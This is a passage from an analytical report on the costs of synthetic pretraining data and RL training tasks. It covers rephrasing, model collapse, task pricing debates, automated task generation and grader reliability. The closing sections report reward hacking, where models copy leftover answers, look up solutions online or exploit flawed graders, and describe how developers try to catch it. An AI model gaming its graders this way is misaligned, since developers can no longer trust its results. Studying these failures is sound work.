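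Training the generator seems to matter a great deal. For the smallest model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, but only 39% with the same prompts and no RL. RL also reduced fabrication. When the generator turned documents into questions and answers, 35% of its output was faithful to the source before RL and 96% after.

Yu and Xiong report the following costs in GPU hours:

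| Stage | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 26 (11.8%) | 29 (4.7%) |
| Generating text | 33 (14.9%) | 89 (14.5%) |
| Pretraining | 162 (73.3%) | 496 (80.8%) |

The data pipeline therefore took 26.7% of the total compute for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger one. Yu and Xiong say the share falls because pretraining takes more compute as the model grows, while the generator stays small. This is correct, but nearly all of the fall comes from the first row, since training the generator takes about the same compute whatever the size of the model.

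The share of compute used to generate text hardly changed. The larger model had 2.75 times as much human text, so the generator had 2.75 times as much to process. The larger model also stopped improving sooner relative to its data, after training on 26 times the amount of human text available, compared with 60 times for the smaller one. If it had also trained on 60 times the amount, pretraining would have taken about 1,150 hours, and generating text would have taken only about 7% of the total. The share therefore depends on how often the model can reuse the generated text, as well as on the sizes of the two models.

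GPU hours are a better measure here than operations, because generation uses chips less efficiently. Pretraining the 1.1-billion-parameter model ran at about 210 trillion operations per second on each chip. FinePhrase's generator produced about 9,200 tokens per second, which is about 63 trillion operations per second at 4N operations per token. Generation may therefore take around three times as long as the operation count suggests.

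SynPro used more compute than repetition in this comparison. Repetition stopped helping the smaller model after about 37 GPU hours, while SynPro used 221. For the larger model, the figures were about 343 and 614. This would be a poor use of compute for a developer with plenty of text and few chips. But if the developer has run out of new text and further repetition no longer helps, the extra hours have no better use in that training run.

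Yu and Xiong also tested whether SynPro depends on an outside generator. They made a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, which had been trained only by repetition, and applied the same RL procedure. This generator closed 68% of the gap, not far below the 79% with the outside one. The resulting data is nearly self-generated, although they still used FLAN to teach the generator to follow instructions and other companies' models to help judge its output.

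### Does training on generated text ruin a model?

If each new model trains only on text from the previous one, errors can build up until the models lose much of the variety of the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this effect, which researchers call model collapse. Yu and Xiong summarise the result by saying that successive training on synthetic data erodes the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare kinds of text.

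A simple calculation shows why rare things go first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A model trained only on these documents could then never learn the fact, and neither could its successors. The probability that the fact has disappeared is about 73% after five such rounds and about 84% after ten. A fact that appears in one document in ten would almost certainly survive.

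This calculation assumes that generated text replaces the human text. If a developer adds generated text and keeps the original, the fact cannot disappear. Adding also limits the random error in how often things occur. With replacement, each round contributes about as much error (measured as variance) as the original sample had, so the error after ten batches is about ten times as large. If the developer instead pools all the batches, the second batch makes up half of the pool and contributes a quarter as much error, the third contributes a ninth, and so on. The total stays below

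1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many rounds follow. The protection has a price, because the pool keeps growing. On a fixed compute budget, the model sees each human document less often.

Keeping the human text does not protect against systematic errors. If a generator tends to invent answers, generating more text repeats the problem, so faithfulness to the source is especially important. Yu and Xiong grouped documents by meaning and found that 99.2% of SynPro's rephrased texts stayed in the same group as their sources, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. The rephrased text was still somewhat more predictable than human text, so some variety was lost. SynPro closed 79% of the gap when it added each new batch of generated text to the earlier ones, but 57% when it discarded the earlier ones.

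*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also points towards mixtures. As Roberts and colleagues summarise it, purely rephrased text did worse than natural text, and the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text. These experiments do not rule out collapse over many generations of models, because they cover at most a few rounds and each round starts from human documents. Future developers may find it harder to keep human text separate, because the web now contains so much generated text. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

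### When do generated tokens beat repeated ones?

A repeated token costs 6M operations, and a rephrased token costs 6M + 4N the first time the model trains on it. Let r be the value of one more repeated token and v the value of a rephrased one, both relative to fresh text. Rephrasing is the better use of compute when

v > r × (1 + 2N / 3M)

If the generator is as large as the model in training, the factor in brackets is 1.67. A rephrased token would then have to be worth 1.5 fresh tokens to be the better use of compute while another repeat is still worth 0.9, but only 0.5 once repeats are worth 0.3. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a 22-billion-parameter model, the factor is only 1.05, so rephrasing is the better use of compute almost as soon as a rephrased token is worth more than a repeated one.

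Roberts and colleagues tested the case where the two models are the same size and text is scarce. They had 5 billion tokens of web text and trained the generator on one pass over that same text, so it could add little outside knowledge. The generator also needed examples of how to rephrase, so they gave it a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents. They measured the compute budget by the number of epochs of training it would allow if the developer generated no text.

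For a 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rephrased text was 13% with a budget of three epochs and 71% with a budget of 24. Without any rephrased text, loss began to rise after three epochs. At every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best result from repetition alone. Mixtures were better for mathematics and code at every budget, but repetition alone was better for question answering up to six epochs.

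The budgets leave out the compute used to pretrain the generator, which is equivalent to one epoch. Including it would add a third to a three-epoch budget but only 4% to a 24-epoch budget, so the case for rephrasing is weakest at small budgets, where its advantage is also smallest. A developer can avoid most of this compute by using an older or smaller model it already has. Rephrasing also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a stronger web dataset.

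A developer with scarce text should therefore usually repeat it two or three times first, then spend a growing share of its compute on rephrased versions, starting earlier for mathematics and code. The largest model in the scarce-text experiments had only 3 billion parameters, so the right share for a frontier model is uncertain. But generated text becomes more attractive as models grow, because larger models tolerate fewer repeats of a fixed corpus and running a small generator takes a smaller share of their training compute.

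## Do cheap training tasks waste compute?

A flawed RL task can waste much more compute than a flawed page of generated pretraining text. The model reads the page only a few times, which wastes very little, but it attempts the task dozens of times and may do so again in later training runs. The compute for those attempts can cost more than the task itself.

### The argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, therefore argue that developers should pay much more for each task. They published the essay in August 2025 on the website of their company, Mechanize, which builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI developers. This gave them a direct financial interest in the conclusion, although that doesn't make it wrong.

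They start with two ways to spend a fixed budget. A developer can pay engineers to build a few tasks by hand, or use procedural generation, in which a program produces many tasks with little work on each. They think the generated tasks are less varied and give the model a weaker training signal.

They then estimate how much compute a task uses. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real code repositories, a model's transcript averaged about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, newer RL tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, which is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

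500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

This is the cost for one training run. Developers use a task in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. With 100,000 tokens, five uses come to $480. That matches their claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient in August 2025. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

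Inferring what a task is worth from the cost of compute assumes that tasks and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $1,000 or a simpler one for $100, and will spend $2,400 on compute either way. The simpler task cuts the total by 26%, from $3,400 to $2,500, so it is a bad deal if the model learns more than 26% less from it. In its R1-Zero run, DeepSeek spent only about 61 cents on a group of 16 rollouts, or about $3 if a task is used five times. At that compute cost, the simpler task would cut the total by 90% and would usually be the better purchase.

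### What does a rollout cost?

The $15 in the estimate is an opportunity cost, based on the API price that customers pay. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that API prices can easily be three times what the compute costs.

The right figure depends on what the developer could otherwise do with its chips. Suppose a million tokens sell for $15 and take $5 of chip time. A developer that has to turn customers away to run rollouts loses $15 of revenue and pays for the chips either way, so the rollouts cost $15. If it can rent more chips instead, the rollouts cost $5. If it runs them at night on chips that would otherwise sit idle, they cost little more than the electricity.

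The $15 figure may be too high even for a developer short of chips, because it would probably have to cut its price to sell many more tokens. But the estimate leaves out the compute for training on the rollouts. If generating them takes 65% of the time in an RL step, including the other 35% raises the estimate from $2,400 to about $3,700.

The number of rollouts is uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek's R1 run, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. A group of 64 is still realistic for hard tasks, where successes are rare. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

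| Tokens per rollout | Cost per million tokens | Rollouts per run | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | 64 | $32 | $160 |
| 100,000 | $15 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $15 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| 500,000 | $5 | 64 | $160 | $800 |
| 500,000 | $15 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 2 million | $15 | 64 | $1,920 | $9,600 |

Before he had seen the Mechanize essay, Greenblatt guessed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A reader pointed out that Mechanize's 320 rollouts (64 in each of five runs) fall within his range for the number of rollouts, so the disagreement is about the cost of each one, which Mechanize puts at $7.50.

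Most of that difference comes from assumptions about transcript length and token price. At $5 per million tokens, a rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50, well within Greenblatt's range. Mechanize assumes transcripts five times as long and a price three times as high, which makes its figure 15 times as high. The two estimates are therefore fairly close for the tasks of August 2025. Greenblatt also expects a lower average because companies train on many smaller tasks, but he accepts that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks. The same reader noted that transcripts for those tasks often run to millions of tokens.

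A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's figure was 10 to 100 times too low. The commenter thought a developer would want about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But a training step normally covers many tasks. Each step of the R1-Zero run, for example, had 512 rollouts spread over 32 questions. A total of 10,000 rollouts therefore seems more plausible for an environment with 100 tasks. Each task would then get 100 rollouts, the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

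The opportunity cost could also change as developers acquire better chips. Another reader of Greenblatt's post expected more efficient chips to free a lot of the compute that companies use to serve customers. Greenblatt replied that companies would probably also use more compute for customers. If he is right, developers will still have to divide their chips between rollouts and paying customers.

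### How much should a developer pay for a task?

Expensive compute justifies paying more for tasks, but how much more depends on how quickly tasks improve as their price rises. A simple model shows the relationship. Let C be the compute cost per task and s the price of the task, and suppose that what the model learns from it is proportional to s^e, where e is a number between 0 and 1. A developer with a fixed budget should choose the price that gives the most learning per dollar, s^e / (s + C). This price is

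s = C × e / (1 − e)

The best price rises in proportion to the cost of compute, as Erdil and colleagues predict, but it also depends heavily on e. If e is 0.5, doubling the price of a task increases learning by 41%, and the best price equals the cost of compute, $2,400. If e is 0.1, doubling the price increases learning by only 7%, and the best price is about $270. Erdil and colleagues support their claim with an analogy to a sports car on cheap tyres, which doesn't help much in choosing between these values.

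Greenblatt partly agrees with Mechanize. He thinks it could be reasonable for spending on each environment to be within the same order of magnitude as the cost of the compute used to train on it. But he expects developers to actually spend about ten times less on environments than on RL compute, and perhaps even less. If compute costs $2,400 per task, spending a tenth as much would mean an average of $240 per task. He thinks Mechanize overstates average spending per environment by a factor of 10 or more, although companies may well pay as much as Mechanize suggests for some of the best ones.

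Greenblatt expects a low ratio because companies have an established way of buying more compute, while it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly without wasting money. Barber and Denain's interviews support this. One founder told them that the company was kept from earning more only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. But if developers want more good tasks than vendors can make, the price of each task could rise steeply even while total spending on tasks stayed far below spending on compute. Greenblatt's reason is therefore better evidence against high total spending than against high prices.

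Greenblatt also calculated how many environments a developer could buy for $1 billion, which he considered a plausible amount for a company that spends tens of billions a year. The last column adds the cost of the compute needed to train on all of them, using Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task and assuming one task per environment.

| Price of each | Number for $1 billion | Compute to train on all of them |
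|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

Training on 10 million tasks would cost four times what Greenblatt thought Anthropic might spend on everything in 2025. A developer that can't afford to train on all the cheap tasks it could buy should spend more of its money on better ones. At $160 of compute per task, training on 10 million tasks would cost $1.6 billion, and buying tasks in large numbers would be realistic again.

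Developers also need varied tasks. Scale AI's head of product for RL environments told Kantrowitz that RL generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations". If a model learns little beyond the kind of work it trains on, one excellent accounting task can't replace ten decent tasks from ten different jobs. This is a reason to avoid both generating thousands of near-identical tasks and spending the whole budget on a few elaborate ones.

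The price of a task is also a poor guide to how much labour went into it. Greenblatt expects engineers to build environments in batches, with one piece of work producing many similar environments. If an engineer spends $10,000 worth of time on a design that yields 100 tasks, each task costs $100, even though far more work went into the design than into a single task built on its own for $1,000.

### How much does it help to find bad tasks early?

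The case against cheap tasks is strongest if developers discover which ones are bad only after training on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand-made task costs $1,000 and is usable 80% of the time, while a generated one costs $20 and is usable 20% of the time. If the developer spends C on compute for every task, good or bad, the cost per usable task is

- hand-made: (1,000 + C) / 0.8
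- generated: (20 + C) / 0.2

Generated and hand-made tasks cost the same overall when C is about $307. Below that, generated tasks are cheaper despite their high failure rate. Above it, hand-made tasks are cheaper because the developer wastes so much compute on bad generated ones.

Now suppose the developer can spend $100 to check each task before training, and the check always identifies the bad ones, so only usable tasks go on to training. To find one usable task, the developer has to buy and check, on average, five generated tasks for $600 or 1.25 hand-made tasks for $1,375.

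| Compute per task | Hand-made, unchecked | Generated, unchecked | Hand-made, checked | Generated, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $1,450 | $900 | $1,535 | $760 |
| $480 | $1,850 | $2,500 | $1,855 | $1,080 |
| $2,400 | $4,250 | $12,100 | $3,775 | $3,000 |

At $2,400 of compute, the check cuts the cost of a usable generated task by three quarters, making it cheaper than a hand-made one. The two checked columns differ by $775 in every row. With a perfect check, neither kind of task wastes compute, so expensive compute is no longer a reason to prefer hand-made tasks.

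No real check is perfect, and the result depends heavily on how many bad tasks the check misses. On average, each usable generated task comes with four bad ones, and each usable hand-made task comes with 0.25. If the check misses a share m of the bad tasks, the extra waste is 4m × C for generated tasks and 0.25m × C for hand-made ones. At $2,400 of compute per task, this cancels the $775 advantage once the check misses about 9% of bad tasks. At $480, it could miss 43%. So a weaker form of the Mechanize argument still holds. As the compute per task rises, a developer needs a more accurate check to make cheap tasks worthwhile.

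An accurate check may cost more than $100. At $7.50 per rollout, $100 buys 13 rollouts. If a task has a 2% pass rate, all 13 will fail about 77% of the time, which makes the task look impossible. A developer that rejected every such task would lose many of the hard tasks it most wants. Running 64 rollouts would cost $480, the same as a training run, and all of them would still fail 27% of the time. The developer can recover some of this cost by also training on the rollouts from the check.

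The calculation is also too pessimistic because a developer wouldn't keep training on a task that never produces a useful signal. Suppose there is no check, but the developer drops each bad task after one run, which costs $480 instead of $2,400. A usable generated task then costs $4,420 in total and a hand-made one costs $3,770. Hand-made tasks are still cheaper, but the difference falls from $7,850 to $650.

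A developer can spot an impossible task from its pass rate, because the model keeps failing, but the pass rate doesn't reliably reveal a faulty grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe models that look up the solution online or find it in later versions of the code repository. If a model cheats successfully on 30% of its attempts, the pass rate looks ideal, so the developer may keep the task for all five runs. The model then learns to cheat, which is worse than learning nothing. A task can also be sound when the developer checks it and become faulty later, once the model is good enough to find the loophole.

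The calculation also assumes that a model learns as much from a usable generated task as from a usable hand-made one, which Erdil and colleagues dispute. If it learned only three quarters as much, the checked cost of $3,000 would be equivalent to $4,000, and the hand-made task at $3,775 would be the better purchase.

In practice, the two kinds of task overlap. Mechanize's *Software Engineering Intern* advertisement lists running frontier models against each task as part of the job, so its product depends on automated checks. The company's *Software Engineer* listing mentions using coding agents to design tasks. An engineer can produce tasks faster this way, which lowers the price of a hand-made task without necessarily lowering its quality.

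### Has the forecast come true?

Erdil and colleagues predicted that by about August 2026, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and increasingly move away from procedurally generated tasks and from tasks made cheaply by large numbers of low-paid contractors.

The evidence on price is incomplete. Barber and Denain's usual price range of $200 to $2,000 dates from around the turn of 2026, less than halfway through the forecast period. Most prices were then still below a few thousand dollars, but they could still rise in the remaining half-year. The range is also too wide to settle the dispute with Greenblatt. It runs from 8% to 83% of Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute, so it includes both his one-to-ten ratio and near parity. Barber and Denain's article quotes the $2,400 from Mechanize, so it is not independent support for that estimate.

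These prices also cover only the tasks that developers buy. A developer that buys one $1,000 task for every nine it generates itself at $20 each spends an average of $118 per task. So Greenblatt's claim about the typical environment could be right even if vendors' prices had reached the level Mechanize predicted.

There is better evidence that developers want more elaborate, expert-made tasks. Halluminate, a nine-person company, sells simulated financial work to train AI agents. Its chief executive claims, according to Inc. Russia, that four of the five large American developers of closed models are paying customers and that annualised revenue has passed $50 million. Professionals who work on company acquisitions wrote and checked the 88 tasks in Halluminate's benchmark. One task requires the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the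 terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the benchmark.

The chief executive also estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for frontier models. At that rate, complexity grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 4 a year, slightly slower than the fivefold growth in transcript length that Mechanize assumed. If price rose in proportion to complexity, a task that cost $500 in August 2025 would cost $1,400 to $2,000 a year later, still short of a few thousand dollars.

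Other vendors make similar claims. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises expert-built tasks that target cases where the best models still fail, including tool-use tasks that require 50 to 100 tool calls. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* argues, much as Mechanize does, that weak tasks waste compute however realistic the simulation around them. Chakra Labs also sells tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Information reports, citing one unnamed source, that annualised revenue at Fleet, a startup that sells environments, rose from $1 million to more than $60 million in under a year. Revenue growth alone doesn't show whether developers are paying more per task or buying more tasks.

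Task quality could also rise without an equal rise in price, because Scale AI licenses ready-made tasks and several customers can share the cost of building one. If a task costs $3,000 to build and five developers license it, each needs to pay only $600 plus the vendor's margin. Task quality could then match the forecast even if the price each developer paid did not.

Google's deal with Mechanize suggests that expertise in building tasks has become very valuable. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that Google was in talks in August to license some of the company's technology and hire some of its staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that Google completed the deal and that Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google DeepMind. The $1.5 billion price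 comes from reports of the talks and is unconfirmed. It would be three times the $500 million valuation at which Mechanize had raised money earlier in the year. However, Google may want these engineers to build automated systems for making and checking tasks as much as to write tasks by hand. Once a developer employs the people who make its tasks, it pays for the tasks through salaries, so there is no market price to compare with the forecast.

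The predicted move away from procedural generation is even harder to verify, because vendors' sales don't include the tasks developers generate themselves. Cheap environments were still common around the start of 2026. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy copies of websites that people had made by letting an AI model write the code. Sellers are also adding automation, as Mechanize's job listing shows. Developers seem to be paying for more expert work, but they can still use generated tasks, especially if the experts design and check what a model produces.

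## Can models build their own tasks and graders?

Models can already build tasks by the thousand for a few cents each. Most systems that do this still start from something people made, such as a code repository and its tests, and they work best where a program can check the result.

### From repository to task

Bug fixing is the easiest kind of task to automate because most large code repositories come with tests. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, turned 128 Python repositories into 50,137 tasks in the following way:

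1. An AI agent installs the repository and runs its tests. A person checks the installation and keeps the repository if more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. A model or a simple program changes the code in a way that may introduce a bug.
3. A program runs the tests again and keeps the change only if it breaks at least one test that passed before.
4. A model writes a bug report from the change, a failing test and the error output.
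5. An agent tries to fix the bug, and the repository's own tests grade the attempt.

About half of the changes (50.1%) broke a test. The share varied with the method:

| Source of the bug | Share that broke a test | Tasks | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several smaller bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | about 0 |
| Asking a model to insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38 cents |
| Editing the code with a simple program | 40.2% | 15,641 | about 0 |
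| Asking a model to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93 cents |
| Asking a model to undo a real change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53 cents |

The project cost $1,360, but that included bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Reports for all of them, at 2.54 cents each, would bring the total to about $2,400, or 5 cents per task. One researcher also spent around 20 hours on the project, mostly checking installations, which adds 2 cents per task at an assumed $50 an hour. Vendors charge at least $200 for most tasks, though this comparison leaves out the work of the volunteers and companies that wrote the repositories and their tests.

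Solving the tasks can easily cost more than making them. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, with a limit of $2 per attempt. Even at an average of 10 cents each, the attempts would have cost about $1,800. The models succeeded 36% of the time. The researchers kept at most three solutions per task, because repeated solutions to easy tasks made the trained model worse, and this left 5,016 examples. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Much of this gain is distillation, since a stronger model wrote the solutions.

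Another experiment compared four sources of bugs by training a smaller model on 507 solutions from each. The model scored 9.2% when the bugs came from undoing real changes, 8.8% when they came from rewriting functions, and 8.6% when they came from editing code with a program. These scores are about equal, given a margin of error of nearly two points. Asking a model to insert bugs produced the most tasks but a score of only 5.7%, so a high yield is a poor reason to choose a method. Rewriting functions costs about 11 cents per usable bug and inserting bugs costs 0.7 cents, but both costs are small compared with that of the later attempts to fix the bugs. Training with model-written bug reports worked about as well as training with the original human ones, at 7.7% and 7.8%.

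Later systems are designed to produce more realistic bugs. In *BugPilot* (2025), an agent adds a feature to the code, and if this accidentally breaks an existing test, the broken code becomes a task. These bugs were harder than SWE-smith's for all three models in the comparison. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes reversing real bug fixes and training a model to create similar bugs in other code.

### Keeping tasks that are hard but solvable

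For RL, a developer also needs to know that the model solves the task sometimes but not always. DeepSeek ran RL on a set of generated tasks and kept only those with at least one success in 100 attempts, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A task with a 2% pass rate has an 87% chance of being kept, and one with a 0.5% pass rate has a 39% chance. A rollout of 100,000 tokens might cost 50 cents, so 100 attempts would cost $50, a thousand times the price of writing a SWE-smith task.

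*Tev* (2026) lists several systems that check before training whether generated tasks can be solved. It also lists one, TMAX, that skips this check and drops unsolved tasks during RL.

A model can write a task it usually can't solve, because making a task can be much easier than solving it. For example, a model can break a program with one edit, and repairing the program then requires finding that edit among thousands of lines. But *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model simply writes a task in one go, models of the same class can generally solve it.

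DeepSeek used a similar asymmetry for tasks such as planning a trip under many constraints. An agent gathers data, writes tools for looking it up, and proposes an easy task with a solution and a program that checks solutions. It then makes the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the checker each time. The checker only has to confirm that a plan meets the constraints, while the solver has to search through a huge number of possible plans. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which created them, solved 12% on the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

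Adding outside information also makes tasks harder. *CLI-Universe* (2026), which generates tasks for command-line agents, used an agent to search technical documents and revise each task to include what it found. Solvers then needed 3.45 times as many turns, and their pass rate fell by 13.3 percentage points.

### Systems that start from less

These systems differ in how much human material they start with.

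| System | Size | Starting material | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 tasks | Repositories and their tests | Existing tests |
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 environments | Real bug reports and fixes | Tests |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments | Task categories and web data | Generated programs |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Thousands of environments | Real files | Programs and model judges |
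| Agent World Model | 10,000 tasks in 1,000 environments | 100 popular domain names | Generated programs and a model judge |
| Absolute Zero | Made during training | No outside tasks | Running code |

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model both to propose programming problems and to solve them. Each problem requires predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or working out a program from examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to supply an answer key. However, the method works only for problems that can be expressed as code, and the base model has already learned to program from human text.

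*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate whole applications, such as online shops and travel sites. The model wrote 1,000 scenarios from 100 domain names. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, then created a database, sample records, about 35 tools for an agent to use, and code to check the results. If something crashed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

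This cost $57.09 per 100 environments, or about 57 cents each, compared with about $20,000 for a vendor's copy of a website. Unlike the vendor's product, these environments have no web pages to click through. In a sample of 100 environments, one model judge found at least one bug in 74% and another in 83%. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the judges estimated that 11.5% to 14% of the tasks were impossible to complete.

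Wang and colleagues used 526 of the environments to train Qwen models with RL. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCLv3, a test of using software tools, and from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, where the agent helps simulated customers. Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 was on simple tasks, where the score rose by 26.7 points, compared with 1.1 points on the hardest tasks. Training a smaller model on ten environments made it much worse, but results improved with 100 environments and again with 526.

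They compared their environments with those made by other synthetic methods, not with human-made environments of the same kind. The closest comparison is with EnvScaler, which also generates environments but starts from existing task sets. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench and worse on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that starting from existing tasks helps most when those tasks resemble the work the model will later do.

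DeepSeek-V3.2's developers did not rely on fully synthetic environments either. About 5% of the model's 85,000 agent tasks had both a synthetic environment and a synthetic prompt. Another 59% paired a synthetic question with real web search, and the rest used real tools with prompts taken from the internet. RL on the fully synthetic tasks alone still substantially improved results on τ²-bench and two other tool-use benchmarks, while RL on only code and search did not. This is good evidence that developers need varied tasks, but it does not show that a generated task is as good as a human-made one of the same type.

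Reports from 2026 on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, describe much larger efforts. *GLM-5* (2026) covers real software problems in nine programming languages. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents built local copies of office software, including its error messages, and repaired inconsistencies before writing any tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) makes the strongest claim, crediting "essentially all" of the gains from post-training to better synthetic data and environments. This is DeepSeek's account of its own model, and other developers may get more from new algorithms. DeepSeek also trained the model to build tasks, rewarding it for both difficulty and correctness. Rewarding difficulty alone would favor broken tasks, since they are the hardest to solve. Employees and outside partners still provided important material by sharing records of real work and examples of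 the model's failures.

### Why graders set the limit

When attempts are cheap, a developer can make up for a low success rate by generating more of them, but more attempts won't compensate for a bad grader, because the grader determines which ones the developer keeps.

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are right is

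pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 47.5 of the 50 correct ones and 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones, so half of the data it keeps is wrong. For 95% of the kept data to be correct, the grader could accept only about 0.26% of wrong attempts, one nineteenth of the original rate.

Adding a second grader can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes. If both graders have these error rates and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to accept leaves about 5% of the kept data wrong. If the second grader instead accepts half of the wrong attempts that got past the first, about 34% is wrong. MiMo's developers looked for disagreement between repeated judgments and between different models to find ambiguous grading criteria. This catches ambiguity, but not errors that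 all the models share. During RL, they used a fine-tuned version of MiMo as the grader, which could easily make the same mistakes as the model in training.

Asking the same judge several times has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues had judges assess 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18%, and an open Qwen model on 23.7%. These figures measure only part of the error, because a judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time.

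The best evidence that graders matter comes from another of their tests, in which they trained the same models on the same tasks with each of three graders. The table shows the models' scores on BFCLv3.

| Grader | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| Model judge alone | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Program alone | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
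| Judge with the program's findings | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

The smallest model got worse when it was trained with the model judge alone. The judge was given only the agent's actions and could not check whether the database had changed. The program could check the database, but it sometimes rejected good work because of a timeout or a flaw in the environment. Combining the two improved results and cost only about $1.80 per training step, or $173 for a full run of 96 steps.

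### Reward hacking and the cost of preventing it

In RL, random grading errors do less damage than the calculation above suggests. If correct attempts pass 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 5% of the time, training still favours correct attempts on average, although it needs more attempts. Errors with a pattern are far more harmful because the model can learn the pattern.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 5% of its attempts, and in another 5% it copies the answer from a file that its developer forgot to delete. If the grader accepts both, training makes both more common. Copying is more reliable than solving the problem, so it is likely to replace honest solutions. More compute makes this kind of reward hacking worse, since it gives the model more chances to find the trick and more training on it.

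A flawed reward can have side effects even when the model doesn't cheat. In the Agent World Model experiments, the reward encouraged models to use tools and penalised refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for resisting hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8, and the researchers think this reward was the likely cause.

Showing the solver the grading criteria can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues replaced the bug report with the test that the solution had to pass. The solver succeeded more often, but a model trained on those solutions was less likely to try to reproduce the bug, an important part of the job. It tried 127 times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 379 times for a model trained with ordinary bug reports.

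The cost of prevention is hard to estimate because Barber and Denain's interviewees describe many rounds of testing but do not give a price. As a rough illustration, suppose a task needs five rounds, each with 16 rollouts and an hour of expert review at $50. The review costs $250, and the 80 rollouts cost $40 at 50 cents each, or $600 at the $7.50 that Mechanize assumes. The total of $290 to $850 is well within the usual price range for a whole task, so quality control could plausibly account for much of what vendors charge.

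Developers are also automating this work. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek divided the job among several agents. One designs a coding task, and another builds it and removes traces of the solution. Several more try to solve it, and an inspector agent checks their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also rechecks tasks whenever it uses them in a new run, which can reveal loopholes that earlier models missed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar loop that rejects tests too weak to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

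These checks replace expert hours with compute, but they still need a trustworthy judge. If the inspector and the solver are versions of the same model, both may overlook the same exploit. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that models had become less prone to exploiting graders over the previous year, but that preventing it was still their top priority.

### Human-made tasks fail too

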